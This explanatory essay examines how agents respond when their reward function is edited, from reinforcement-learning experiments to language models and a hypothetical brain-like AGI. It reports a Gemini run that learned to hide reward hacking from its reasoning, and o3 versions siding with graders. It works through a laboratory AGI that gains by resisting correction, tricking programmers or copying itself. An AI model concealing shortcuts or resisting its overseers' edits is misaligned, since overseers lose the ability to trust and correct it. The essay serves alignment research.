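The agent first has to learn which situations are close together, which it does by exploring at random and training a network to give similar descriptions to situations that are one action apart. With this change, PlaNet, DreamerV2 and a neural-network version of Dyna all came close to the best possible performance after the reward fell. On Mountain Car, the Dyna agent needed about 30,000 records, whereas the ordinary version failed with 4.5 million.

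PlaNet and DreamerV2 learn from sequences of events, so deleting single records would have left gaps. The researchers instead kept the sequences and blanked out the outdated rewards. The agents could then keep learning from old experience how the arm moved, without also learning T1's old reward.

*Partial Models for Building Adaptive Model-Based Reinforcement Learning Agents* (Alver, Rahimi-Kalahroudi and Precup, 2024) divides the agent's model instead. The agent sorts situations into groups with similar rewards and learns a separate reward predictor for each group. In these tests it always found three groups: T1, T2 and everywhere else. When the agent receives a reward unlike any it has seen in a group, it discards that group's old records and retrains only that group's predictor. If the reward changes only at T1, the predictor for T2 isn't retrained, so it can't forget anything.

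This agent adjusted much faster than the one with local forgetting. It also worked when the researchers added random noise to the rewards and made the ground around T1 slippery. Sorting situations by reward suits a world with three clearly different reward levels, but it might work less well if an edit changed many small rewards at once. Both repairs also need good exploration at the start, because the agent has to learn which situations belong together before anything changes.

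The 2023 tests were also small. The arm needed only about 25 actions to reach a target, and Rahimi-Kalahroudi's team warned that longer tasks would require better planning and better memory.

### Newer agents and changes in the world

The agents that failed these tests date from 2018 to 2020, so their failures are weak evidence about what current agents can do. DreamerV3, the successor to DreamerV2, appeared in 2023, and researchers have since studied how it adapts. But recent studies have mostly changed how the environment behaves and kept the goal the same.

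Yang (2026), in *Changepoint-Aware World Models*, doubled gravity for a simulated walker or halved the strength of its motors. DreamerV3 recovered poorly when it kept all its old experience and much better when it kept only the most recent 10,000 steps. After a milder increase in gravity, discarding old experience hurt performance because much of it was still accurate. The walker's score levelled off at about 716, compared with about 900 for an agent that kept everything. A change to the reward at T1 is an extreme case of this, since nearly everything the agent knows remains true. Clearing all its old records would remove the few wrong ones along with everything it knows about T2.

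Domberg and Schildbach (2026), in *Self-adapting Robotic Agents through Online Continual Reinforcement Learning with World Model Feedback*, damaged the joints of simulated robots and put socks on the rear wheels of a real model car. They didn't change the reward function, but their version of DreamerV3 might detect such a change, because it starts retraining when its predictions, including those of reward, go wrong. Mesbah and Wu (2026), in *Before We Adapt*, tested whether learned models still work in rooms with a different layout, and left changes to the rules of the world, including its rewards, for future work.

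In *Reward-Free Continual Adaptation for Resilient Space Robots* (2026), Orsula, Olivares-Mendez and Martinez froze DreamerV3's reward predictor and retrained only its model of how the robot moves, because a damaged robot in space may have no way to measure how well it is doing. The simulated robots recovered quickly at first, but their performance later became unstable and declined. An agent built this way would not adjust to a reward edit at all, because it trains its policy on the rewards it predicts, and nothing that happened after the edit could change those predictions.

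These studies don't show whether DreamerV3 would pass a test like LoCA, but they suggest that researchers building adaptable robots usually expect the robot's body or surroundings to change while its goal stays fixed.

### Giving the agent the new function

The agents in the LoCA test have to learn the new reward from experience. Designers who edit a reward function already know the new one, and some agents can use it directly. Van Seijen and colleagues note that PETS, a planning method from 2018, learns a model of its environment but not of the reward. It predicts where different sequences of actions would lead, then scores those predictions with the reward function its designers wrote.

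If the designers change T1's reward from 4 to 1 in the reward function, PETS will use the new number in its next plan, without having to visit T1 or unlearn old rewards. Agents with successor features can also use a new reward function directly. Van Seijen's team counts PETS's need for a reward function as a limitation, since an agent in an unfamiliar world may have nobody to write one. But it helps designers who want to change what an agent pursues.

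Even so, the planner's model has to be good enough to find the new goal. A PETS agent that had always headed for T1 might have learned little about the route to T2, and editing the reward function would not supply the missing information.

An agent's response to a new reward function also depends on how far ahead it searches. Suppose a planner is 12 steps from T1, searches ten steps ahead, and uses a stored value for whatever comes later. Its designers have given it the new reward function but have not changed its stored values. Its search towards T1 stops two steps short of the goal, where the stored value is still 4 × 0.97² = 3.76. The calculation never includes the new reward of 1, so the agent sets off for T1. When it gets closer, it can foresee the smaller reward and has no reason to go in, but it may stay nearby because the stored values around it still reflect a reward of 4.

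### Relabeling old experience

Many agents neither plan nor use the reward function when they act, but they do keep records of their experience. Each record usually contains a situation, the agent's action, the situation that followed and the reward the agent received. After the reward function changes, designers can relabel these records, which means replacing each old reward with the one the new function would have given.

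In the lever example, replaying an old press did not change the lever's stored value because the record still contained the old reward. If the designers first relabel the record with the new reward, replay lowers the value, and the agent learns to avoid the lever without pressing it again or having a model of the world. Similarly, if they relabeled every visit to T1, replay would spread the lower value back step by step to the middle of the grid.

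In PEBBLE, a method that Kimin Lee, Laura Smith and Pieter Abbeel published in 2021, people watch pairs of short clips of an agent and choose the behaviour they prefer. A neural network learns a reward function from their choices. Each new batch of choices changes that function, so the rewards stored with the agent's past experience go out of date. PEBBLE therefore relabels this experience, recalculating the rewards every time the function changes. Otherwise, the agent would go on learning from earlier, cruder guesses about what people wanted.

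Blanking out rewards, as in the experiments with PlaNet and DreamerV2, solves part of the same problem. Those agents had to discover the reward change themselves, so they could discard an old reward but had no function for calculating the new one.

Relabeling works only if the stored records contain the information needed to compute the new reward. They must also include examples of the behaviour the designers now want, or the agent will learn from replay what to avoid but not what to do instead. Some training methods discard each batch of experience after one use, which leaves nothing to relabel.

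### Language models

Large language models first learn to predict text, and many then go through reinforcement learning. The model writes answers, and a grader scores them. The grader may be a program that checks whether code works, or another model trained to predict what people prefer. The training algorithm then adjusts the model's internal numbers, called weights, to make answers like the high-scoring ones more likely.

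A trained language model produces each word from its weights and the text so far. Its designers could rewrite or delete the grader that supplied the reward during training, and the model would give the same answers as before. A change to the reward can therefore affect the model only through further training.

A case at OpenAI shows how a habit can outlast the reward that encouraged it. OpenAI reported in *Where the goblins came from* (2026) that its models had mentioned goblins and gremlins more and more often from GPT-5.1 onwards. Investigators traced much of this to a reward for an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets they checked, that reward tended to favour answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" over answers to the same problem without them. The personality accounted for only 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of its mentions of goblins.

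The reward applied only when the model had instructions to be nerdy, but its habit of mentioning goblins grew at almost the same relative rate without those instructions. OpenAI thinks the habit spread partly because some highly rewarded answers became examples for later training, so the model learned to imitate its own mentions of goblins.

OpenAI removed the reward and filtered examples containing the creatures out of its training data. Those examples, like old records of T1, could have kept teaching the behaviour after the reward was gone. But GPT-5.5 had started training before anyone found the cause, and it also tended to mention goblins. OpenAI added an instruction to its coding tool, Codex, telling the model to avoid them. The instruction suppresses the behaviour in Codex but doesn't remove it from the weights, and OpenAI published a command that lets users delete the instruction and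 restore the behaviour.

Further training can also change something the designers didn't intend to change. Dragan and Popa (2026), in *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*, describe a training run at Google in which a penalty meant to reduce reward hacking (earning a high score without doing the task as intended) was accidentally applied to the model's written reasoning.

Features of the model's solutions that suggest reward hacking became 26% more common, according to a passage from Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) that Cheng (2026) quotes in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*, even though words associated with such shortcuts became 61% less frequent in its reasoning. The training would have seemed to be working to anyone who judged it by what the model wrote. The share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% at the start of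 training to 36.4% by the end.

The model could avoid the penalty by no longer taking shortcuts or by no longer mentioning them, and it mostly learned to stop mentioning them. In a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning, the model kept mentioning shortcuts about as often as before. This is good evidence that the penalty caused the drop in mentions, although it comes from a small run that Google did not use for any released model.

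Some language models also seem to have learned what graders reward, and to act on that knowledge. *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs* (Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues, 2026) tested this with a method that resembles outcome devaluation. The researchers changed what a model believed about its reward without rewarding or penalising anything it did.

The researchers trained two copies of a model on invented articles and textbooks. In one copy's texts, graders reward a certain coding style and OpenAI's leadership prefers the opposite style. The other copy's texts reversed these preferences. The researchers then asked both copies to write code and compared how often they used the first style. If the model ignored graders and followed its developers, each copy would use the style that its texts said the leadership preferred, whereas if the model had only learned a fixed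 habit, both copies would write the same way.

They applied this test to versions of OpenAI's o3 model saved at different points in reinforcement learning, before any safety training. The later versions sided with the grader more than the earlier ones. In a test of honesty, the model had to promise a supervisor that it would not use a restricted tool, then found that it couldn't finish the job without the tool. Reading that graders reward honesty, or that they reward finishing the task, strongly affected whether the late version kept its promise but made little difference to the early version.

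These models still don't consult the grader's code, so a secret edit to it would not affect them. But if they found out about an edit, they might change their behaviour before any training on the new reward. This complicates the use of further training to correct a model's behaviour. Højmark and colleagues warn that a model penalised for misbehaving may learn only that this grader penalises misbehaviour, and could behave differently when it believes nobody is grading.

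## What would editing the reward code of a brain-like AGI change?

Editing the reward code of a brain-like artificial general intelligence (AGI) would probably change how it treats immediate rewards before it changed its long-term aims, and some of those aims might never change. An AGI could do the full range of intellectual work that people do. A brain-like one would also keep learning by reinforcement throughout its life, as Steven Byrnes and others think the brain does, from a reward function that programmers wrote. Nobody has built one, so any answer has to rely on what animals do when rewards change and on reasoning about the different ways a machine can store values.

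### The learning part and the hardwired part

Byrnes divides the brain into two parts. The learning part, which includes the cortex, produces thoughts such as "I'll press the lever and then drink the sugar water" and predicts what each will lead to. The hardwired part, in the hypothalamus and brainstem, consists of genetically specified circuits that implement rules such as "eating is good when hungry". It responds to each thought with a signal that Byrnes calls valence. The animal keeps a thought and acts on it if the valence is positive, and replaces it with another if the valence is negative.

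The hardwired part has no concept of a lever or of tomorrow. It receives some raw information from the senses, but its only information about the future comes from the learning part's predictions. In an AGI, programmers would write the hardwired part. Byrnes describes it in *New version of “Intro to Brain-Like-AGI Safety”* (2026) as a slot in the source code that can hold any reward function. Programmers could read and rewrite that slot line by line, while the learning part would be a huge mass of unlabeled learned connections.

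One of the predictions is an overall estimate of how good a thought is, which corresponds to the critic in reinforcement learning. The hundreds of others, which Byrnes calls visceral predictions, are each about a particular bodily event, such as tasting salt or feeling sick. *Incentive Learning vs Dead Sea Salt Experiment* estimates that in rodents the critic takes up perhaps 20% of the striatum and related structures, and each visceral prediction a tiny fraction of 1%.

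A change in an animal's body can therefore alter its motivation by two routes. In the first, the critic's estimate changes because feelings such as thirst are among its inputs. Rats that had drunk sugar water when thirsty had learned that it was good in that state, so when they were thirsty again and thought of pressing the lever for sugar water, the critic's estimate for that thought was high. Rats without that experience had no such estimate.

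On the second route, the predictions stay the same and the hardwired part responds to them differently. The salt lever made a rat expect the taste of salt whether or not it needed any. Once the drugs imitated a salt shortage, an innate rule turned the same expectation into positive valence, so the rat needed no new experience.

Thirsty rats presumably have an innate rule about drinking too, but the second route did not help them at the lever. Byrnes's explanation is that visceral predictions start closer to an event than the critic's estimates do. Byrnes gives the example of someone whose crush will date them only once they have a proper job. Two months later, the hope of romance still motivates them to spell-check a cover letter, but doing so doesn't make their heart race.

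In January 2026 Byrnes added a correction that this account was too simple. After Dickinson gagged on the watermelon in Sicily, even the distant idea of eating one would have turned his stomach, so at least some visceral predictions in people must reach that far. Byrnes suggests that the brain may have several predictors of nausea, and that the bite let one set train another. Alternatively, the illness may first have become linked to signals that only a real watermelon produces, such as its smell, and the bite then extended the link to signals that imagination can also produce. Byrnes still holds that the critic reaches further than the visceral predictions.

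The model fits both experiments, but Byrnes built it already knowing their results and accepts that it allows other explanations, such as a difference between salt and sugar water. Byrnes also thinks devaluation experiments are a poor way to learn about the brain compared with tracing its connections, because several explanations usually fit the same behaviour. The model is more useful here for thinking about which of a machine agent's evaluations come from the reward code and which come from something the agent learned earlier.

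### One edit in four designs

Suppose an AGI runs a chemistry laboratory. Its reward code gives 10 for making a new compound and 4 for repeating an old experiment to check the result. Either project takes four steps, with the undiscounted reward coming at the end. The AGI makes new compounds nearly all the time. Its programmers want more checking, so they cut the reward for a new compound to 1.

An agent that has only a stored policy carries on making compounds, because it doesn't use the reward code when it acts. Further training can change the policy, though slowly at first. Under one standard rule, each finished project changes the agent's preference for that kind of project by

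η × (reward − usual reward) × (1 − probability of choosing it)

With a learning rate η of 0.1, an agent that chooses compounds 99% of the time changes its preference by 0.1 × (1 − 10) × 0.01 = −0.009 after the first disappointing compound. An agent that chose them half the time would change it by −0.45, fifty times as much. The usual reward also drifts down towards 1, where compounds are no longer disappointing. From then on, the agent has to make an occasional check, which has a reward of 4, to learn that something better exists. If it never makes one, or if training has ended, it will go on making compounds.

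An agent that chooses by looking up stored values also starts by making compounds, because its stored value for starting one is still 10. Each finished compound lowers the value of the last step, and the drop passes back one step at a time. With the same learning rate, the value of the last step falls below 4 after 11 compounds, but the value of starting a project, which decides what the agent does, takes 45 compounds to fall that far.

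The agent will eventually correct its values if programmers cut a reward it keeps collecting, but it may not if they raise a reward it never collects. If the programmers had left compounds at 10 and raised checks to 20, an agent that never checked anything would have gone on valuing checks at 4.

A planner that ends its search with a learned value responds only partly to the edit at first. Suppose it looks two steps ahead, scores what it finds with the new code, and uses a stored value from before the edit for anything later. At the start of a project, it finds no reward within two steps, only a stored value of 10, so it begins. Halfway through, its search reaches the finished compound and the reward of 1, so it gives up, and it may then start another project. Balleine's full rats behaved similarly when they pressed the lever but didn't open the flap.

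The fourth kind of agent predicts the outcome of each project and scores it with the current reward code. It scores making a compound at 1 and checking an old result at 4, so it checks the old result without first having to make a compound and receive the lower reward.

| Design | Changes at once | Changes after new experience | May never change |
|---|---|---|---|
| Stored policy | nothing | its tendencies, if training continues | responses in situations it no longer meets |
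| Stored value function | nothing | values of the things it does, last step first | low values of things it avoids |
| Planner that ends its search with a learned value | plans whose rewards lie within the search | the learned values beyond the search | values of situations it doesn't return to |
| Planner that consults the reward code | every plan it can predict to the end | its predictions | mistakes about outcomes it never explores |

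The last design is the only one in which a reward edit changes the agent's plans and leaves its knowledge alone, because that design stores no evaluations. The agent has learned only what leads to what, and it works out afresh how good each result is. The other three designs store numbers that the agent calculated under the old code, and replacing the code does not recalculate them.

The last design is also the least practical for an agent with long projects, because it has to predict every plan all the way to its rewards. Seth Herd (2023), in *Human preferences as RL critic values*, points out that people often predict only a few steps and estimate the rest, as leading game-playing programs do.

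Byrnes's AGI mostly belongs with the third design. Byrnes explains in *Reward Function Design* (2025) that complex plans generally get their score from the critic, not the reward function. An edit could still act immediately through the second route if it changed how the hardwired part responds to something the AGI already predicts. If visceral predictions fade as quickly in an AGI as Byrnes thinks they do in rats, this immediate effect would mainly apply to events close at hand. The programmers might see the AGI turn down a nearly finished compound and conclude that the edit had worked, even though its plans for the following month still aimed at making compounds.

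In Byrnes's model, unlike most of the theories of habit described earlier, habits and plans are both thoughts that the same critic evaluates. A person first walks to a shelf for sweets because they think of the sweets. After enough repetitions, the thought of walking to the shelf has a positive value of its own, and the person may set off without thinking of sweets. If this is right, an old habit in an AGI would be another out-of-date value in the critic. But if some habits contain no values, as the experiments on repetition in mice suggest, they belong with the stored policy, and correcting the critic would not remove them directly.

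### How good is the comparison with devaluation?

None of the animal experiments edited a reward function. The reward a rat gets from eating can be written as a function, *R*(food, hunger). Feeding the rat changes its hunger but not *R*, whereas editing an AGI's reward code replaces its reward function with a different one.

The rat's critic has thirst and hunger among its inputs, so it can learn one value for sugar water when the rat is thirsty and another when it is hungry, and then switch between them. An AGI's critic would normally have no input showing which version of the reward code was running. Programmers could add one and train the AGI under several versions, which would make switching between those versions more like a change in thirst, but this would not prepare the AGI for a version nobody had thought of during training.

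Taste aversion is even less like an edit to the reward code, because the rat learns it. Nausea is bad for the rat both before and after the experiment. After the illness, the rat predicts that sucrose leads to nausea, so the change takes place in the learning part of its brain.

Some medicines come closer to editing the reward function. Byrnes describes alcoholics who take disulfiram and people addicted to opioids who take naltrexone as in effect editing their own reward function to agree with what they value. Naltrexone is the better example because it blocks the receptors that opioids act on, so the same dose of an opioid produces less reward. Disulfiram instead changes the consequences of drinking by making it cause sickness.

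Engineers can also intervene in a machine in ways that experimenters can't in a rat. They can relabel its old experience with the new rewards and replay it, as some artificial agents already do, so the laboratory AGI would not have to make 45 compounds to learn that they are now worth less. They can test the edit on a copy first, or reset the critic and retrain it under the new code while keeping the AGI's knowledge of chemistry. The long delays in the four designs therefore apply when programmers change the code and do nothing else.

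These tools have limits. Byrnes thinks a safe reward function would have to depend partly on what the AGI is thinking, so any records used for relabeling would need to include its thoughts. Resetting only the critic requires values and knowledge to be stored separately. Byrnes expects they will be, but notes in *Perils of under- vs over-sculpting AGI desires* (2025) that another alignment researcher, John Wentworth, expects a single learned structure containing both.

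### Would the agent allow the correction?

A capable AGI might know about its programmers, its reward code and the way its own values change, whereas rats don't know that anyone is about to devalue their food. Such knowledge creates difficulties that no devaluation experiment has tested.

The agent may avoid the experiences that would correct it. The value-based agent that never checked a result did this without intending to. Byrnes calls doing it on purpose "deliberate incomplete exploration", and his example is that he has never smoked because he doesn't want to become addicted. Smoking would produce reward, which would create a new desire he doesn't want. An AGI could similarly avoid whatever its programmers had started to reward. This could be useful if the AGI's values were good and the reward code had a flaw, but it would also protect bad values from correction.

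Even if the agent has the right experience, its values may not change. Byrnes thinks that predicting a bodily reaction can sometimes trigger it. If someone is terrified of spiders, just thinking of one causes alarm, and the brain may then treat the alarm as confirmation of its prediction. Thousands of encounters with harmless spiders may not cure the fear, although carefully designed exposure therapy can. An AGI with this feature might need retraining designed around its specific mistake.

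On the other hand, Byrnes expects that an AGI's upbringing will matter little after it has spent years learning in the real world. Its behaviour would come to depend on its reward function and on what that world is like, just as grown-up children in a distant city often drop the habits their parents taught them. This suggests that a reward edit would eventually change the AGI's behaviour. However, the prediction applies only to an agent that keeps learning freely, not to one that blocks or avoids certain lessons.

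More seriously, the agent may foresee the edit and try to prevent it. *[Intro to brain-like-AGI safety] 10. The technical alignment problem* (revised in 2026) describes an AGI that wants to cure cancer and sees its programmer opening a laptop. It rejects the idea of letting the programmer change its goal because it predicts that this would make a cure less likely. It decides instead to trick the programmer into leaving it alone, which it predicts would make a cure more likely.

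The laboratory AGI would have a similar reason to resist. Suppose it expects to complete 100 more projects. Without the edit, it will make 100 compounds, worth 1,000 under its present reward code. With the edit, it will do 100 checks, worth only 400 under the same code. Preventing the edit is therefore worth 600 to it. An agent with only a stored policy cannot make this comparison, but a planner that consults the reward code can if its model of the world includes the programmers, so the design that adjusts most promptly to an edit is also well equipped to anticipate it.

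Today, when an agent misbehaves, researchers switch it off, change the reward function or the training environment, and try again. Byrnes thinks this will keep working for some time and then fail, because an agent that is good enough at planning will treat the researchers' intervention as an obstacle. It might hide its aims or copy itself to another computer. The reward function would correct the critic only after such a plan had succeeded, which would be too late.

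The argument depends on the agent caring mainly about the state of the world in the more distant future. Byrnes calls resistance to change a very strong default for such agents, but not a certainty, because they can also have other desires. Most people accept that their wishes will change over the decades, and many are glad afterwards that they did, even though they would refuse to be brainwashed.

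Byrnes suggests that an AGI might judge each plan both by its results and by whether people stay in control while the AGI carries it out. In the laboratory, the AGI would lose 600 by its own standards if it allowed the edit, so it would do so only if it valued keeping people in control at more than 600. With 1,000 projects ahead, it would lose 6,000. A fixed bonus for leaving people in control could therefore be enough in a small test but too little when more was at stake. *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* seems to raise a related concern, listing as a possible failure that desires about future results might crowd out desires to be honest or helpful.

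In the discussion below *Plan for mediocre alignment of brain-like model-based RL AGI* (2023), Byrnes stresses that an AI chooses its plans using the desires it has at the time, so it could release a plague today even if it would feel terrible about it tomorrow. A less worried commenter argues that people resist having their values changed mainly when they distrust the process, and that an AI clever enough to destroy humanity would also be clever enough not to throw away something it might later value. But this requires the AI to care now about what it may want later, and someone would have to give it that value.

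### Editing the critic directly

If the critic holds the out-of-date values, programmers could try to change it instead of waiting for it to learn. Herd, who has worked on computational models of the brain, proposed this in 2023. Herd suspects that human preferences, including those for abstract things such as freedom, are largely the output of a critic. A similar critic in an AGI would let programmers see how strongly the AGI was drawn to whatever it was thinking about. They could ask it to think about helping people get what they want, then strengthen the connections from the concepts active at that moment to the critic. The changed critic would guide the AGI's plans immediately and train new habits over time.

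Byrnes's 2023 plan is similar. Byrnes compares the edit to what happens when someone you greatly admire tells you that the moon is wonderful, and you become a lifelong moon enthusiast. In his account, a thought's value is roughly a weighted average of the values of its parts, so valuing the moon highly also makes moon posters and trips to the moon attractive. Programmers would look for the activity in the AGI that represents "human flourishing", perhaps by noting what becomes active when someone in a video says the words. They would then give that activity a very high value.

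Programmers might easily pick out the wrong concept, such as a person in a video talking about human flourishing. Byrnes therefore wants them to study when the activity corresponding to a concept occurs and what it connects to before making the edit. They would also have to make the edit after the AGI has understood the concept but before it is able and willing to resist. They could not simply set every other value to zero, because an AGI that saw no value in recharging its batteries would have to work out why it should do so each time. Byrnes suggests letting the old values fade while the AGI learns to value whatever helps it reach its new goal.

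An edited critic also keeps learning from the reward code. In the laboratory, suppose the programmers leave the rewards at 10 for a compound and 4 for a check, but raise the stored value of every step of a check from 4 to 12. The AGI starts checking results. Each check brings a reward of only 4, so after three checks the value of the last step is below 10. The values of the earlier steps fall afterward, and the AGI eventually goes back to making compounds. Programmers who change the critic would also have to change the reward code to match, or limit the critic's further learning.

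Byrnes thinks that unlimited learning pushes an AGI towards exploiting every flaw in its reward function, for example by forcing people to give it positive feedback. Freezing its values would prevent this, but would leave it with a fixed liking for a vague concept in a changing world. People decide whether a strange new way of living counts as flourishing by consulting their own sense of whether it is good. An AGI without human social instincts would have only its learned associations, which might conflict. Largely for this reason, Byrnes has become more pessimistic about the plan since 2023. A commenter replies that models such as Claude Opus already reason sensibly about fairly unfamiliar cases, using moral intuitions acquired in training.

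A different objection to Herd's proposal was that a person's preferences can't simply be whatever the critic would respond to. The commenter who raised it pointed out that heroin would strongly excite the brain's reward system, yet most people who have never tried it do not want it. Herd replied that the critic also evaluates the consequences people foresee, and gives a life of addiction a very low value. But Herd agreed that people acting out of habit may not use the critic until after they have acted, if at all. Herd also lists problems that editing the critic would leave unsolved, including deciding what the AGI should want, identifying its concepts, and keeping its values from shifting later.

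Testing an edited critic in a safe setting would be of limited help. *[Advanced Intro to AI Alignment] 2. What Values May an AI Learn?*, which also treats the critic's values as central to the problem, emphasises the leap from training to situations in which an AI could take over.

### Getting the reward function right earlier

The harder it is to correct an AGI's values later, the more its initial reward function matters. In *We need a field of Reward Function Design* (2025), Byrnes complains that researchers have hardly studied what that function should be. Byrnes estimates that a 300-page textbook on reinforcement learning devotes a few paragraphs to choosing a reward function and the rest to maximising it. Yet this tiny part of the code enormously influences what the agent learns to do. If programmers reversed the rewards for winning and losing in AlphaZero, DeepMind's board-game program,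 and trained it from the beginning, it would become extremely good at losing. If they instead reversed the rewards of a fully trained AlphaZero, it would have to unlearn a policy and a critic built for winning.

Byrnes's main example of the difficulty is lying. Programmers might write a rule that penalises an AGI for telling lies, but the penalty can only follow lies that somebody detects, so in practice the rule penalises getting caught. Rewording the rule can't fix this while the reward depends only on what people can observe. Byrnes therefore wants research into reward functions that also depend on what the agent is thinking, and regards human compassion as evidence that such functions can work.

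In Byrnes's account, people learn to recognise another person's feelings when that person is physically present, because innate detectors of faces and voices supply a reliable signal only then. When nobody is there, the part of the brain that learned to recognise those feelings keeps making predictions but stops learning. People can therefore feel bad about harming someone far away, and they don't gradually learn from the lack of unpleasant consequences that such harm is fine. If Byrnes is right, evolution determined both what was rewarding and which experiences could change a value. Programmers could try to do the same, but a value protected this way would also be slower to correct if they later found a mistake in it.
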